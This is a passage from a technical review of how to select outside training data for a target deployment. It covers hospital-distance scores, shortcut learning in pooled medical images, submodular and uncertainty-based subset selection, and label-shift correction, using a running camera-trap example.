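Labels added nothing here, which is encouraging for anyone with an unlabelled query set. The score also needs little data, since scores from 50 samples correlated at 0.955 with scores from 2,000. But this was a weak test of labels. A logistic classifier that takes the outcome as one more input can detect that more patients die at one hospital, but it would need terms combining the outcome with the features to detect that different kinds of patients die there. That difference can't be detected from unlabelled data either.

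The correlation is also weak with or without labels. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the variation between pairs of hospitals. The correlation is also for replacing a hospital's data, whereas the practical question is usually about adding to it. The effects of replacing and adding data had a correlation of 0.47, partly because both are calculated by subtracting the same baseline AUC.

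Shen and colleagues then used the score to choose three hospitals to add. With only its own data, hospital 199 had an AUC of 0.842. Adding the three closest hospitals raised this to 0.855, adding the three farthest lowered it to 0.826, and adding a mixture of the same size from all hospitals left it at 0.842. (The paper's text credits both the gain and the loss to the "worst three", but it also states that the closest three did best, so the gain must come from the closest three.) The score predicts this order, but the gaps are small. At typical mortality rates, 400 test patients include only 20 to 40 deaths, and the paper shows this test for only two hospitals. At the other, hospital 443, the LSTM improved slightly even with the three farthest hospitals.

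*Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026), a follow-up that shares two researchers with the earlier study, gives more reason for doubt. It used the same 12 hospitals and measured accuracy separately for each racial group. The researchers started with 1,000 patients from the test hospital and added up to 1,000 from another. When they added only patients of one group, the distance score did not correlate significantly with that group's gain in accuracy at any hospital, for either white or Black patients.

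Which hospital's data was added seemed to matter a lot. On average, the best addition raised accuracy for Black patients by 4.2 points, the median addition raised it by 0.6, and the worst lowered it by 4.1. Some of this spread is luck, because Tan and colleagues identified the best and worst after seeing the results. About 2% of hospital 199's patients are Black, or roughly eight in a test set of 400, so one patient's result changes the accuracy there by about 12 points.

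Tan and colleagues instead propose choosing sources by "mean discrepancy", the difference between the share of patients the model predicts to be positive and the share who actually are. Changes in this discrepancy tracked changes in accuracy. But computing it requires labelled test patients and a model trained on the added data, and anyone who has both can measure accuracy directly. The link is also partly arithmetic, since a model's error rate can't be lower than its mean discrepancy.

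Distance between datasets is an inconsistent predictor of benefit outside intensive care too. *A Multisite Super Learner for Survival Prediction with Limited Target-Site Data* (2026) predicts the onset of dementia for 1,850 people at ten research sites. It reports that its method did better at sites with a closely matching source, such as A and G. But its results show little benefit at site G, and lower error than the comparison model at site B, which had no close match.

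### A shortcut from hospital to disease

Adding data from a new source can hurt a model even if it makes the training data more like the test data. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed this in *When More is Less* with four public collections of chest X-rays, treating each as one hospital. Each collection has between 100,000 and 243,000 images, and the researchers used nine yes-or-no labels, such as pneumonia. For each label and each ordered pair of hospitals, they trained one model on the first hospital and another on both, then tested both models on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, the diseased and the healthy at each hospital, and scored each model by its accuracy on the group where it did worst.

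Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 settings, or 43%. When the researchers cut the combined data to the size of the single-hospital set, the share rose to 51%. These settings should have been close to the best case for outside data, because the test also included the added hospital.

Compton and colleagues attribute the harm to models using the hospital as a shortcut for predicting disease. Pneumonia appears in 6.8% of the images in the MIMIC collection and 1.3% of those in the NIH collection. A model trained on only one collection can't exploit this difference, but a model trained on both can lower its training loss by recognising the hospital, without getting any better at detecting pneumonia.

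Networks can easily recognise which hospital an image came from. One network, given only the 8 by 8 pixels at the centre of an image, picked the right one of the four collections 73% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Networks that Compton and colleagues trained only to detect disease also encoded the hospital almost perfectly, even for hospitals not in their training data.

If a model uses the shortcut, its accuracy should rise on the patients for whom the shortcut gives the right answer (the ill at MIMIC and the healthy at NIH) and fall on the others. Compton and colleagues found this pattern in 37 of the 47 harmed settings. Learning more about the disease itself should not lower accuracy on any group.

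Adding a hospital with few cases may cause part of the harm simply by lowering the disease rate in the training data, which makes the model predict disease less often for everyone. When a disease is rare, the patients who have it are likely to be the group the model does worst on. The harm did tend to be larger when the added hospital's disease rate was lower relative to the original's.

The obvious fix is to balance the two hospitals' disease rates by discarding healthy images from the hospital with less disease. Balancing improved 45 of the 47 settings where adding the second hospital had hurt, but the balanced model beat the single-hospital model in only 33 of those 45. Balancing made results worse in 26 of the 61 settings where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discards data. The improvements also don't show which explanation is right, because balancing both removes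 the shortcut and raises the overall disease rate.

Matching the rates doesn't always break the link between hospital and disease either. Suppose a pale patch on an X-ray can come from pneumonia or from one hospital's scanner. If the model can't identify the hospital from the image, it will diagnose pneumonia in too many healthy patients at that hospital, even when the disease rates are equal. Consistent with this, Compton and colleagues found that balancing failed most often for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung. For that label, the model's internal representation contained the least information about the hospital.

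Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, report a more extreme case. They trained a linear probe for breast screening in Newfoundland and Labrador, where only 149 of 5,997 exams were suspicious, and added abnormal exams from two public collections to make up for the shortage. The AUC on local patients fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. A separate classifier identified which collection an image came from almost perfectly.

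But their design made the shortcut as strong as possible, because every outside image was abnormal and its origin alone was enough to predict the label. They also fixed the number of abnormal exams in each training batch, so outside cases displaced local ones. The result is good evidence against borrowing only abnormal exams, but weaker evidence against pooling collections that also include normal ones.

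### Ranking sources before collecting them

All of these comparisons need at least some of the other source's records. Zhang and Rothenhäusler estimate a source's usefulness from only the average of each feature in the target, current and candidate data, so a buyer could rank sources from summary statistics. In one test, they predicted incomes in California from survey data on 30 Californians and 1,000 people from one of ten other states. By their measure, New York and New Jersey were more useful than Pennsylvania and Ohio, and they did give lower error on average. The two sources were weighted instead of pooled, and on average weighting never did worse.

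The method can be unstable when samples are small or when there are more candidate sources than features. It also assumes that shifts are random, which fits differences between states better than differences between two hospitals whose scanners leave different marks on every image.

Anyone who already has the candidate data can look at more than averages. In *To Add or Not to Add*, Çağlar and Temizel (2026) score a set of images against a small, correctly labelled set from the same distribution as the test data, which is in effect a labelled query set. An image raises the total if it resembles the images in the small set, has a plausible label and isn't a near-copy of another image. Irrelevant and mislabelled images lower the total, and they recommend adding the set if the total is positive.

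To check the score, they trained models on 1,151 candidate sets across 46 tasks and measured the true gain from each set. The average rank correlation between score and gain was 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the best of 20 existing metrics. Metrics that measure only how realistic or varied the images are reached at most 0.34, about as weak as the distance between hospitals. Labels probably account for part of the difference, because a similarity metric can score relevant images highly even when their labels are wrong. Labels must help less when few candidate sets have such errors, which may be the case for hospital records with reliable outcomes.

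The value of any source also depends on how much local data a site already has. Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, combined nine intensive care databases with 400,000 patients. They report that a site with very little local data does best with a model trained only on outside data, a site with more does best by refitting that model on its own patients, and a site with plenty does best by training on its own patients alone, because the outside data add nothing. With the fox weights, too, the tolerable bias shrank as the matching sample grew. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) likewise reports that training on several institutions' records gave only modest gains over a full local dataset, and that the benefit was clearest where local data were limited. The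 results from 12 hospitals with 1,500 training patients each might therefore look different with 150 or 15,000 patients each.

### From whole sources to single examples

An experiment that adds a whole hospital measures the average effect of all its patients. If half of them help and half hurt, the net effect may be zero, even though adding only the helpful half would have been worthwhile. Tan and colleagues came closest to testing a selected subset when they added only one racial group from another hospital, and they found that adding more patients did not reliably bring larger gains. But race is a coarse way to divide patients, so this result is weak evidence about choosing them by their medical features.

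The hospital experiments also can't show whether choosing examples individually would avoid shortcuts, and choosing them this way could create new ones. If the ecologist takes the pool images that look most like her park's, she may end up with foxes mostly from one camera and jackals mostly from another, which links the background to the species. A score that rates images one at a time can't detect this, because each image may be a good choice on its own.

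Most of these experiments start from labelled local data and measure what outside data add to it. An ecologist with only unlabelled images has no local training set, so she must choose entirely among outside examples. Shen and colleagues came closest to her situation when they replaced one hospital's data with another's, and there the best distance score had a correlation of only 0.3 with the result.

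## Selecting with an unlabelled query set

The distance between two hospitals is one number for a whole source. With embeddings, the ecologist can score every pool image against each of her 300 park images, even without knowing which species the park images show. For a pool of 200,000 images, that means 60 million scores, which a computer can produce quickly, but deciding which images to keep is harder.

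### Thresholds and clusters

The usual score is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest rule keeps every pool image whose similarity to at least one park image exceeds a threshold. Hulkund and colleagues also set a minimum number of park images that must exceed the threshold, and tried 1, 10 and 100. If one match is enough, a single odd query picture, such as one of a ranger's hand over the lens, brings in every pool image that resembles it. If an image needs 100 matches out of 300, three park pictures of a species can't bring in any pool images by themselves.

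Clustering selects images in whole groups instead of by a threshold, so it keeps even the images at the far edge of a chosen cluster. Hulkund and colleagues sorted the pool's embeddings into 1,000 clusters and kept those whose centres were closest to the query images. They adapted the idea from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for filtering web images, which used 100,000 clusters and kept those closest to the images of ImageNet, a clean dataset.

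If the method picked one of 1,000 equal-sized clusters for each of 300 park images, the subset could hold at most about 30% of the pool. The best camera-trap subsets from this method held 25%, 75% or 90% of the pool, so the largest left out only a tenth of it. The sizes above 30% suggest that Hulkund and colleagues added the closest clusters first until the subset reached a fixed share of the pool.

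Both methods often did worse than training on the whole pool, even with the best of several settings for each. An ecologist without labelled test images couldn't tell which setting was best.

### Relevance and coverage

Suppose the query set has two images, a fox at night and a heron by day, and the ecologist can select only two pool images. Image $a$ has similarity 0.9 to the fox and 0.1 to the heron. Image $b$ has 0.88 and 0.1, and image $c$ has 0.2 and 0.6. If she ranks the pool by best similarity to any query, she selects $a$ and $b$, so her training set has no image that resembles the heron.

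Relevance is the average similarity of the chosen images to their closest query, which is 0.89 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.75 for $a$ and $c$. Coverage is the average similarity of the queries to their closest chosen image, which is 0.50 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.75 for $a$ and $c$. Beck, Pham and Iyer (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Submodular Information Measures for Targeted Data Subset Selection*, define coverage in the same way but measure relevance by counting the chosen examples that belong to the targeted group.

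Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would admit $c$, but in a real pool it would also admit thousands more images that look vaguely like the fox.

Near-duplicates like $a$ and $b$ are common in practice. Camera traps shoot in bursts, so the five pool images closest to a park image may be five frames of one animal. Hübotter, Bongni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Learning at Test-Time*, prove that the nearest $N$ examples may give a model no more information about a query than the single nearest one. In their example, the query is about Michael Jordan's age and number of children, and the two nearest sentences both give his age.

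To measure the effect, for each test passage they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small older language model, on 50 passages chosen from 210 million. Nearest-neighbour selection reduced the loss to 78.3% of its starting value, and their own method, SIFT, which discounts repeated information, reduced it to 73.5%. How much repetition matters depends heavily on the pool. Four of the 13 text sources gained more than 11 points from SIFT, and the others gained less than four. On grant texts from the US National Institutes of Health, nearest-neighbour selection reduced the loss to 84.9% and SIFT to 53.8%, but on Hacker News posts the figures were 79.2% and 78.4%.

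### Matching the whole query set

Another way to get coverage is to make the subset as a whole resemble the query set. Moment matching does this by matching summary statistics, most simply the average embedding. In the example, we can treat each image's two similarities as its coordinates, with the fox query at (1, 0) and the heron query at (0, 1). The average query is (0.5, 0.5). The average of $a$ and $b$ is 0.56 away from it, and the average of $a$ and $c$ is 0.16 away, so moment matching ranks $a$ and $c$ above $a$ and $b$.

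Averages can mislead, though. Two copies of an image at (0.5, 0.5) would match the average query perfectly and resemble neither animal. Kernel matching avoids this by comparing examples pair by pair. With a kernel $k$, a function that measures how similar two examples are, the squared distance between subset $S$ and query set $Q$ is

$$\operatorname{mean}_{s,s' \in S} k(s,s') \;-\; 2\operatorname{mean}_{s \in S,\, q \in Q} k(s,q) \;+\; \operatorname{mean}_{q,q' \in Q} k(q,q')$$

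The first term penalises a subset whose members resemble each other, which discourages duplicates. The middle term rewards relevance to the query set, and the last term doesn't depend on which subset is chosen. With a suitable kernel, such as one that decays smoothly with distance, this quantity is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

A version that uses clusters takes less computation. The ecologist groups her 300 park images into, say, 30 clusters and assigns each pool image to the nearest centre. If 45 park images fall in one cluster, that cluster gets 15% of the budget, or 750 of the 5,000 images.

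*CRAFT* (2026), a method for choosing translation data, includes a justification for this proportional rule. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, obeys

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_Q \,\|\, P_S) \;\le\; \sum_i \hat{P}_Q(i)\, L\, \varepsilon_i \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat{P}_Q \,\|\, \hat{P}_S)$$

where $\hat{P}_Q(i)$ is the share of queries in cluster $i$, $\varepsilon_i$ is that cluster's diameter, and $L$ is a constant that limits how quickly the densities vary. Proportional allocation makes the last term almost zero. Using more clusters shrinks the diameters, but it makes the shares less certain. With 300 queries, a cluster that truly holds 3% of the park's images has a standard error of about one percentage point, a third of its share. If its true share is 1%, the standard error is more than half of it.

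Every pool image also has a nearest centre, however distant, so a cluster of heron pictures may fill its quota with snowy owls if the pool has no herons.

*CRAFT* combines this rule with a second step that needs labels. The task is translation from English to Hindi, so the English sentence is the input and the Hindi sentence is the label. The first step clusters the English side of 10,000 query pairs and divides a budget of 20,000 pairs in proportion. The second step clusters the Hindi side too. Within English cluster $i$, a candidate whose Hindi sentence falls in Hindi cluster $k$ has the cost

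$$\sum_j p(j \mid i)\, \|\mu_j - \mu_k\|$$

where $p(j \mid i)$ is the share of the queries in English cluster $i$ whose translations fall in Hindi cluster $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\mu_k$ are centres of Hindi clusters. The method keeps the cheapest candidates.

A translation model trained on the selected pairs scored 43.2 on BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. Two random subsets scored about 30. Matching only the cluster proportions and drawing at random within clusters gave 32.7. Most of the gain therefore came from ranking candidates by their translations, which requires a labelled query set. The 32.7 result also used labels, because that version clustered the English and Hindi sentences together.

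The experiment's queries were the first 10,000 pairs of the corpus that also supplied the pool, so it is unclear how the deployment differed from the pool. *CRAFT* defines success as performance on the query pairs and describes no separate test set. A method that has seen the query translations may do worse on new sentences.

Matching inputs also assumes covariate shift. In the earlier example of foxes and jackals, a subset that matched the park's share of reddish images would contain far too many jackals if the shift were actually label shift. The error shrinks if the embedding separates the two species better than coat colour does.

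### Submodular mutual information

Coverage has diminishing returns, since the tenth picture of a fox at night adds less than the first. A function $f$ that scores sets is submodular if it always behaves this way, so that for any sets $A \subseteq B$ and any item $x$ outside $B$,

$$f(A \cup \{x\}) - f(A) \;\ge\; f(B \cup \{x\}) - f(B)$$

The submodular mutual information between a subset $A$ and the query set $Q$ is

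$$I_f(A;Q) = f(A) + f(Q) - f(A \cup Q)$$

For example, let $f$ count the kinds of scene in a set. If $A$ has night, snow and forest scenes and $Q$ has night, forest and river scenes, then $I_f = 3 + 3 - 4 = 2$, the number of kinds they share. Choosing the $A$ with the highest $I_f$ gives the subset that overlaps most with the queries.

Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues (2021), in *PRISM*, derived a family of such measures. One of them, FLQMI, comes from the facility-location function, which adds up how close each item is to its nearest chosen item, much as a planner might place fire stations. With $s(x,q)$ for the similarity between a pool example $x$ and a query $q$,

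$$I(A;Q) = \sum_{q \in Q} \max_{x \in A} s(x,q) \;+\; \eta \sum_{x \in A} \max_{q \in Q} s(x,q)$$

The first sum is coverage times the number of queries, the second is relevance times the number of chosen examples, and $\eta$ sets the weight on relevance.

| Subset | Coverage sum | Relevance sum | Score at $\eta = 1$ | Score at $\eta = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $b$ | 1.00 | 1.78 | 2.78 | 18.8 |
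| $a$ and $c$ | 1.50 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 16.5 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 1.48 | 1.48 | 2.96 | 16.3 |

The preference switches from $a$ and $c$ to $a$ and $b$ when $\eta$ passes about 1.8.

Trying every subset is impossible for a real pool, so the method starts with an empty subset and repeatedly adds the example that raises the score most. At $\eta = 1$, $a$ alone scores 1.9, $b$ scores 1.86 and $c$ scores 1.4, so the method adds $a$ first. Adding $b$ next would raise the score by only 0.88, because the fox already has a closer match. Adding $c$ would raise it by 1.1, of which 0.5 comes from covering the heron, so the method adds $c$ second.

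If the function is submodular and never falls when an item is added, the greedy subset scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest score possible at that budget. FLQMI meets both conditions, but mutual information built on other submodular functions doesn't always. The guarantee covers only the score, so it helps the ecologist only to the extent that a high score leads to an accurate model.

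The other members of the family balance relevance and coverage differently. The graph-cut version, GCMI, adds up all similarities between chosen examples and queries. It scores $a$ at 1.0, $b$ at 0.98 and $c$ at 0.8, so it selects $a$ and $b$. *COBRA* (2024), which selects extra training data for models with few labelled examples, shows that ordinary nearest-neighbour retrieval is a special case of GCMI. Another facility-location version, FLVMI, also measures how well the chosen images represent all the pool images that resemble the queries. This favours coverage, but it needs all 40 billion similarities within a pool of 200,000 images, while FLQMI needs 60 million.

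FLQMI's coverage term stops mattering at large budgets, because it can't grow once the subset includes the closest pool image to each query. With 300 queries, that takes at most 300 images, and the best subset fills the rest of its budget by similarity to the nearest query alone. If the budget is 5,000, at least 4,700 images come from the same ranking that chose $a$ and $b$.

Kothawade and colleagues tested the family in 2021 on classes that were rare in the training data. For CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small photographs, they picked two classes at random and made them scarce. The starting training set had 8,400 labelled images, 400 of them from the scarce classes. The pool had 24,300 images with the same imbalance, and the query set had ten images from the scarce classes. They trained a network on the starting set, selected images from the pool, revealed their labels, added them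 to the starting set and retrained. Across four image datasets, accuracy on the scarce classes rose by 20 to 30 percentage points, about 12 points more than with existing methods.

A companion paper, *Submodular Mutual Information for Targeted Data Subset Selection* (Kothawade, Kaushal and colleagues, 2021), reports results for one budget on each of two datasets. One of them is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

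| Method | CIFAR-10, 400 images added | MNIST, 70 images added |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on scarce classes before adding data | 11.2% | 52.8% |
| Random images | +2.8 points | +1.1 points |
| Best existing method (GLISTER-TSS) | +16.5 | +22.9 |
| GCMI | +17.6 | +29.4 |
| FLQMI | +20.2 | +34.4 |
| Log-determinant version, which also rewards variety | +26.5 | +28.0 |

Most of the improvement over random images came from relevance alone, since GCMI achieved it without a term for coverage. In *PRISM*'s pool, fewer than 5% of the images came from the scarce classes. A random selection of 400 would include about 19 of them, so finding more is a large gain in itself. Variety added nearly nine points on CIFAR-10 but slightly lowered the gain on MNIST.

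These experiments differ from the ecologist's problem in several ways. In *PRISM*, similarity was the dot product of two images' gradients, and computing the query gradients required the query images' true labels. The companion paper used the network's own predictions instead. Even without true labels, someone had to know that the ten query images came from the scarce classes, and a random draw from the park's cameras doesn't provide that information. The pool was unlabelled, so the task was active learning. The selected images were always added to an existing training set, so the experiments never compared a subset with the whole labelled pool. ORIENT, a later method that uses the same family of functions, works with labelled query sets.

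### Reducing uncertainty about the queries

Similarity between ordinary embeddings ignores what the model already knows. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, instead score a candidate by how much its label would reduce the model's uncertainty about the queries. Their measure, the expected predictive information gain or EPIG, is

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_* \sim p_Q}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\left[ H(y_* \mid x_*) - H(y_* \mid x_*, x, y) \right]$$

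$x$ is a candidate with unknown label $y$, and $x_*$ is a query input with unknown label $y_*$. $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits. The formula needs no query labels because it uses the model's predictions instead.

Suppose a park image shows a fox-like animal at dusk, and the model gives equal weight to two hypotheses. The first is that such animals are foxes with probability 0.9 and otherwise jackals, and the second is that they are foxes with probability 0.1. Fox and jackal are then equally likely for the park image, so its label has an entropy of 1 bit. If a similar pool image turns out to be a fox, the probability of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9 and the probability that the park image shows a fox rises to 0.82, which reduces the entropy to 0.68 bits. A jackal label would reduce it by the same amount, so the pool image has an EPIG of 0.32 bits. A deer image that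 both hypotheses classify correctly has an EPIG of zero, even if it looks exactly like the park's deer.

Bickford Smith and colleagues got many hypotheses from one network by running it 100 times with random parts switched off. In one test, the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits in equal numbers. EPIG clearly beat random choice and BALD, an older criterion that favours examples informative about the model's parameters, whether or not that information is relevant to the queries. However, EPIG still did well when the researchers replaced the target inputs with samples from the pool. So the query set may have contributed little, and the result is better evidence for measuring uncertainty in predictions than for using unlabelled queries.

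*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) traces the idea to a measure that David MacKay proposed in 1992. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Active Learning under Pool Set Distribution Shift and Noisy Data*, used it with an unlabelled evaluation set whose distribution could differ from the pool's. The ecologist's situation is the same, except that her pool already has labels. EPIG averages over a candidate's possible labels because it was designed to decide what to label, but she could compute the change from the actual label.

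EPIC, a recent variant in *When, Where, How* (2026), chooses examples for models that use labelled rows in their input to make predictions on tabular data, without retraining. It adds a candidate row with each possible label in turn and measures how the predictions on the target rows change. A row scores zero if no possible label would change those predictions.

Hübotter, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *Active Few-Shot Fine-Tuning*, come closest to the ecologist's case. They imagine an image classifier on someone's phone, with unlabelled photographs from the user and a labelled pool to choose from. Their method, ITL, treats the network as a linear function of its embeddings. The uncertainty about a query $q$ after training on a set $A$ then depends only on embeddings:

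$$\sigma_A^2(q) = k(q,q) - k_A(q)^\top (K_A + \lambda I)^{-1} k_A(q)$$

Here $k$ is the dot product of two embeddings, $k_A(q)$ lists the dot products between $q$ and the chosen examples, $K_A$ contains the dot products between pairs of chosen examples, and $\lambda$ represents noise. SIFT uses the same formula for a single query.

With the fox and heron coordinates above, the uncertainty starts at 1 for each query. With $\lambda = 0.1$, training on $a$ and $b$ reduces it to 0.07 for the fox and 0.99 for the heron. Training on $a$ and $c$ reduces it to 0.12 and 0.24. The formula discounts $b$ because $a$ already provides almost the same information. It also shows when the pool is inadequate, because some uncertainty about a query can remain even after training on the whole pool.

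The formula can also prefer examples that look less like the deployment. In the earlier regression example, selecting by closeness gave a much less precise slope, whereas selecting by uncertainty would take the inputs farthest from zero. This advantage disappears if the method scales all embeddings to the same length, as SIFT does.

ITL's main test was on CIFAR-100, with ten of its 100 classes as the target. Hübotter and colleagues used a network pretrained on other images and selected pool images in batches of ten. ITL beat random selection and every other method they tried. Ranking by cosine similarity started ahead of random selection but soon fell behind, because the images it chose were redundant. However, the target and pool images came from the same collection and differed only in their classes, whereas a park also differs from the pool in scenery, lighting and cameras.

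### What similarity leaves out

Similarity between inputs gives no information about whether their labels agree. If two sources use different names for red squirrels, their images look equally relevant to a park with red squirrels. A fox picture mislabelled "jackal" also scores as well as a correctly labelled one, and if such errors are more common among animals that live in the park, a targeted subset may contain a higher proportion of them than the pool. ITL has the same weakness because its formula doesn't use labels.

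Similarity also does not show whether the model would learn anything from an image. In the North Carolina survey where 56% of images showed white-tailed deer, matching the query distribution with a budget of 5,000 would mean selecting about 2,800 pictures of deer, an animal that many pretrained models already recognise. EPIG would skip most of them. But it relies on the model's uncertainty, so it would also skip images that the model misclassifies with confidence, for example because it has learned to associate a forest background with deer.

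All of these methods also depend on how the embedding measures similarity. An embedding of camera-trap images may encode the setting, as the X-ray networks of Compton and colleagues encoded the hospital, and so place two night shots of different animals closer together than a night shot and a day shot of the same fox. Beck and colleagues' guarantees for FLQMI and GCMI exclude this problem by requiring targeted examples to be more similar to the queries than untargeted ones are.

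The choice of embedding matters more for some tasks than others. *Foundation Model Insights and a Multi-Model Approach* (2025) studied subset selection without a separate deployment. Embeddings from large general-purpose models consistently beat those from networks trained on the dataset itself when the classes were fine-grained, such as bird species or pet breeds. The advantage shrank when the classes were broad and the labels noisy. In *CRAFT*, replacing neural embeddings with weighted word counts lowered the BLEU score only from 43.2 to 41.1, still far above random selection. But *CRAFT* also used the query translations, which may have compensated for the cruder measure of similarity.

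The ecologist can check an embedding with little effort before she relies on it. She could pick 20 park images at random, look at the ten nearest pool images for each, and see whether they share the animal or only the background.

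## Selecting with a labelled query set

Once an expert has identified the animals in the 300 park images, the ecologist can start with the species counts, which don't require an embedding.

### Matching the park's classes

The crudest rule drops every pool image of a species not found in the park. A stricter rule also samples the remaining species in the same proportions as in the park. Hulkund and colleagues test such rules on real deployments.

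Suppose the pool has 800 images of gazelles, 150 of zebras and 50 of lions, while the park's images are 10% gazelles, 60% zebras and 30% lions. If the ecologist wants to match those shares exactly and use no image twice, she can keep at most about 167 images, because the pool's 50 lion images are 30% of that number. She keeps 17 gazelles, 100 zebras and 50 lions. This discards 783 gazelles and 50 zebras, more than four-fifths of the pool, without adding any lion images.

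Weighting the whole pool gives her a larger effective sample than taking the matched subset. The ratio of park share to pool share is 0.125 for gazelles, 4 for zebras and 6 for lions. If she multiplies each image's loss by the ratio for its species, the weighted pool is equivalent to about 237 equally weighted images, by the same approximation as in the wetland example, compared with 167 for the matched subset. Repeating images of zebras and lions during training has much the same effect as weighting them.

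Class matching optimizes for the average picture in the park, which may not be what she cares about. A subset that mirrors the park contains few images of its rare species, so it could do badly on macro F1. Dropping classes absent from the query set is also risky, because 300 images can easily miss a rare species, and if she drops that species from the pool, the model can never predict it. A list of known local species is a safer guide to what to drop than the query set.

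The counts also can't distinguish one gazelle picture from another. The 17 that she keeps might be daytime shots from a zoo.

### Correcting the model instead of the data

Under label shift she can leave the pool alone and adjust the trained model's answers. Bayes' rule gives the correction. If $p_T(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to species $y$, then

$$p_Q(y \mid x) = \frac{\dfrac{p_Q(y)}{p_T(y)}\; p_T(y \mid x)}{\displaystyle\sum_{y'} \dfrac{p_Q(y')}{p_T(y')}\; p_T(y' \mid x)}$$

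The ratios are the weights above, and the denominator makes the results add up to one. Suppose a model trained on all 1,000 images assigns a blurred animal probabilities of 0.70 for gazelle, 0.25 for zebra and 0.05 for lion. Multiplying by the ratios gives 0.0875, 1.00 and 0.30, which rescale to 0.06, 0.72 and 0.22. The predictions now reflect the park's frequencies, and the model was still trained on every image in the pool.

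Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, measured how much correcting for class frequencies improves accuracy on an artificial problem with two classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class and tested it on sets in which the first class made up between 10% and 90% of examples. Correcting with the true frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0% when the first class made up 10% of the test set, and from 88.5% to 92.0% when it made up 90%. At 40% and 60%, the correction made almost no difference. So a moderate change in class frequencies may not be worth correcting, whether by adjusting the model or by discarding data. An earlier paper with nearly the same title, Latinne et al. (2001), reported a gain of 5.8% on a real task, labelling maps from remote-sensing data.

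The correction relies on calibrated probabilities. If an overconfident network gives a lion picture 0.999 for gazelle and 0.001 for lion, the ratios lower the gazelle probability only to 0.95. Matching or weighting during training doesn't depend on the probabilities in this way, and training on a matched subset also takes less compute. But anyone who claims that a class-matched subset beats the whole pool should show that it also beats the whole pool with corrected outputs, since the correction takes almost no compute.

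### Class frequencies without labels

Both the correction and the matching depend on the park's class frequencies, and under label shift unlabelled images are enough to estimate them. In the fox and jackal example, coat colour served as a crude classifier, and solving $0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.74$ for the fox share $q$ gives the 90%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do the same with any classifier and any number of classes. Run the classifier on held-out pool images with known labels, and record in a matrix $C$ what share of each true class it assigns to each predicted class. Then run it on the unlabelled park images and record the shares of its answers, $\tilde{q}$. Label shift leaves the appearance of each species unchanged, so $C$ holds in the park too, and the park's true class shares are

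$$q = C^{-1}\,\tilde{q}$$

The classifier can be inaccurate or biased as long as $C$ is invertible. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) builds on this estimator, starting from the same linear system.

Saerens and his co-authors had proposed a different, iterative method in 2002 that uses the predicted probabilities. It starts with the pool's class frequencies, corrects the model's probabilities for each park image to match the current frequencies, averages the corrected probabilities to get new frequencies, and repeats. In the fox example, the estimate begins at 50% and rises to 64%, 73%, 78%, and on towards 90%. The first step gives 64%, the same share that covariate shift implied. Averaging a model's predictions over the park therefore assumes covariate shift, while the later steps come from assuming label shift.

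In the artificial problem, the iterative estimate was closer to the truth than the matrix estimate at every class share tested. With a true share of 10%, the iterative method gave 14.7% and the matrix method 18.1%. Part of the gap is probably because the matrix was filled in from the training examples, on which a network is more accurate than on new ones. Despite their errors, the estimates recovered most of the available accuracy, 93.6% and 93.1% against 94.0% with the true frequencies.

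An unlabelled image carries less information about class frequencies than a labelled one, but the cameras collect unlabelled images with no extra work. In the fox example, the standard error of the estimated fox share is about four percentage points with 300 unlabelled images and about two with 300 labelled ones. With 3,000 independent unlabelled images, it drops to 1.3 points, lower than with the 300 labelled images.

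This advantage depends on the classifier. Lipton and colleagues show that with $n$ held-out pool images, $m$ park images and $k$ classes, the squared error of the estimated ratios $w$ is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_{\min}^2}\left(\frac{\|w\|^2 \log n}{n} + \frac{k \log m}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the classifier's confusion matrix. It shrinks towards zero when the classifier can barely separate some pair of classes, and one such pair is enough to spoil the guarantee for all of them. A classifier that calls every red and grey squirrel "squirrel" has $\sigma_{\min} = 0$ for those two species, and no number of images will separate their shares.

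The estimate also goes wrong when animals look different in the park. Suppose the park's foxes are greyer than the pool's, so that 65% of them look reddish instead of 80%. Foxes are still 90% of the animals, but only 60.5% of the images now look reddish, so the method gives a fox share of 68%. She couldn't detect this error from the unlabelled images. The method also fails when the park has a species that the pool lacks, because the classifier has to assign images of that species to other species.

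### What the right answers add

If the ecologist knows only the class frequencies, she still has to choose zebra images at random. Labels on individual queries let her estimate whether a particular pool image would improve the model.

Suppose the model has parameters $\theta$ and takes one training step of size $\eta$ on a pool example $z$. Write $g_z$ for the gradient of the loss on $z$ and $g_q$ for the gradient of the loss on a query $q$. The step moves the parameters by $-\eta g_z$, and to a first approximation the query loss changes by

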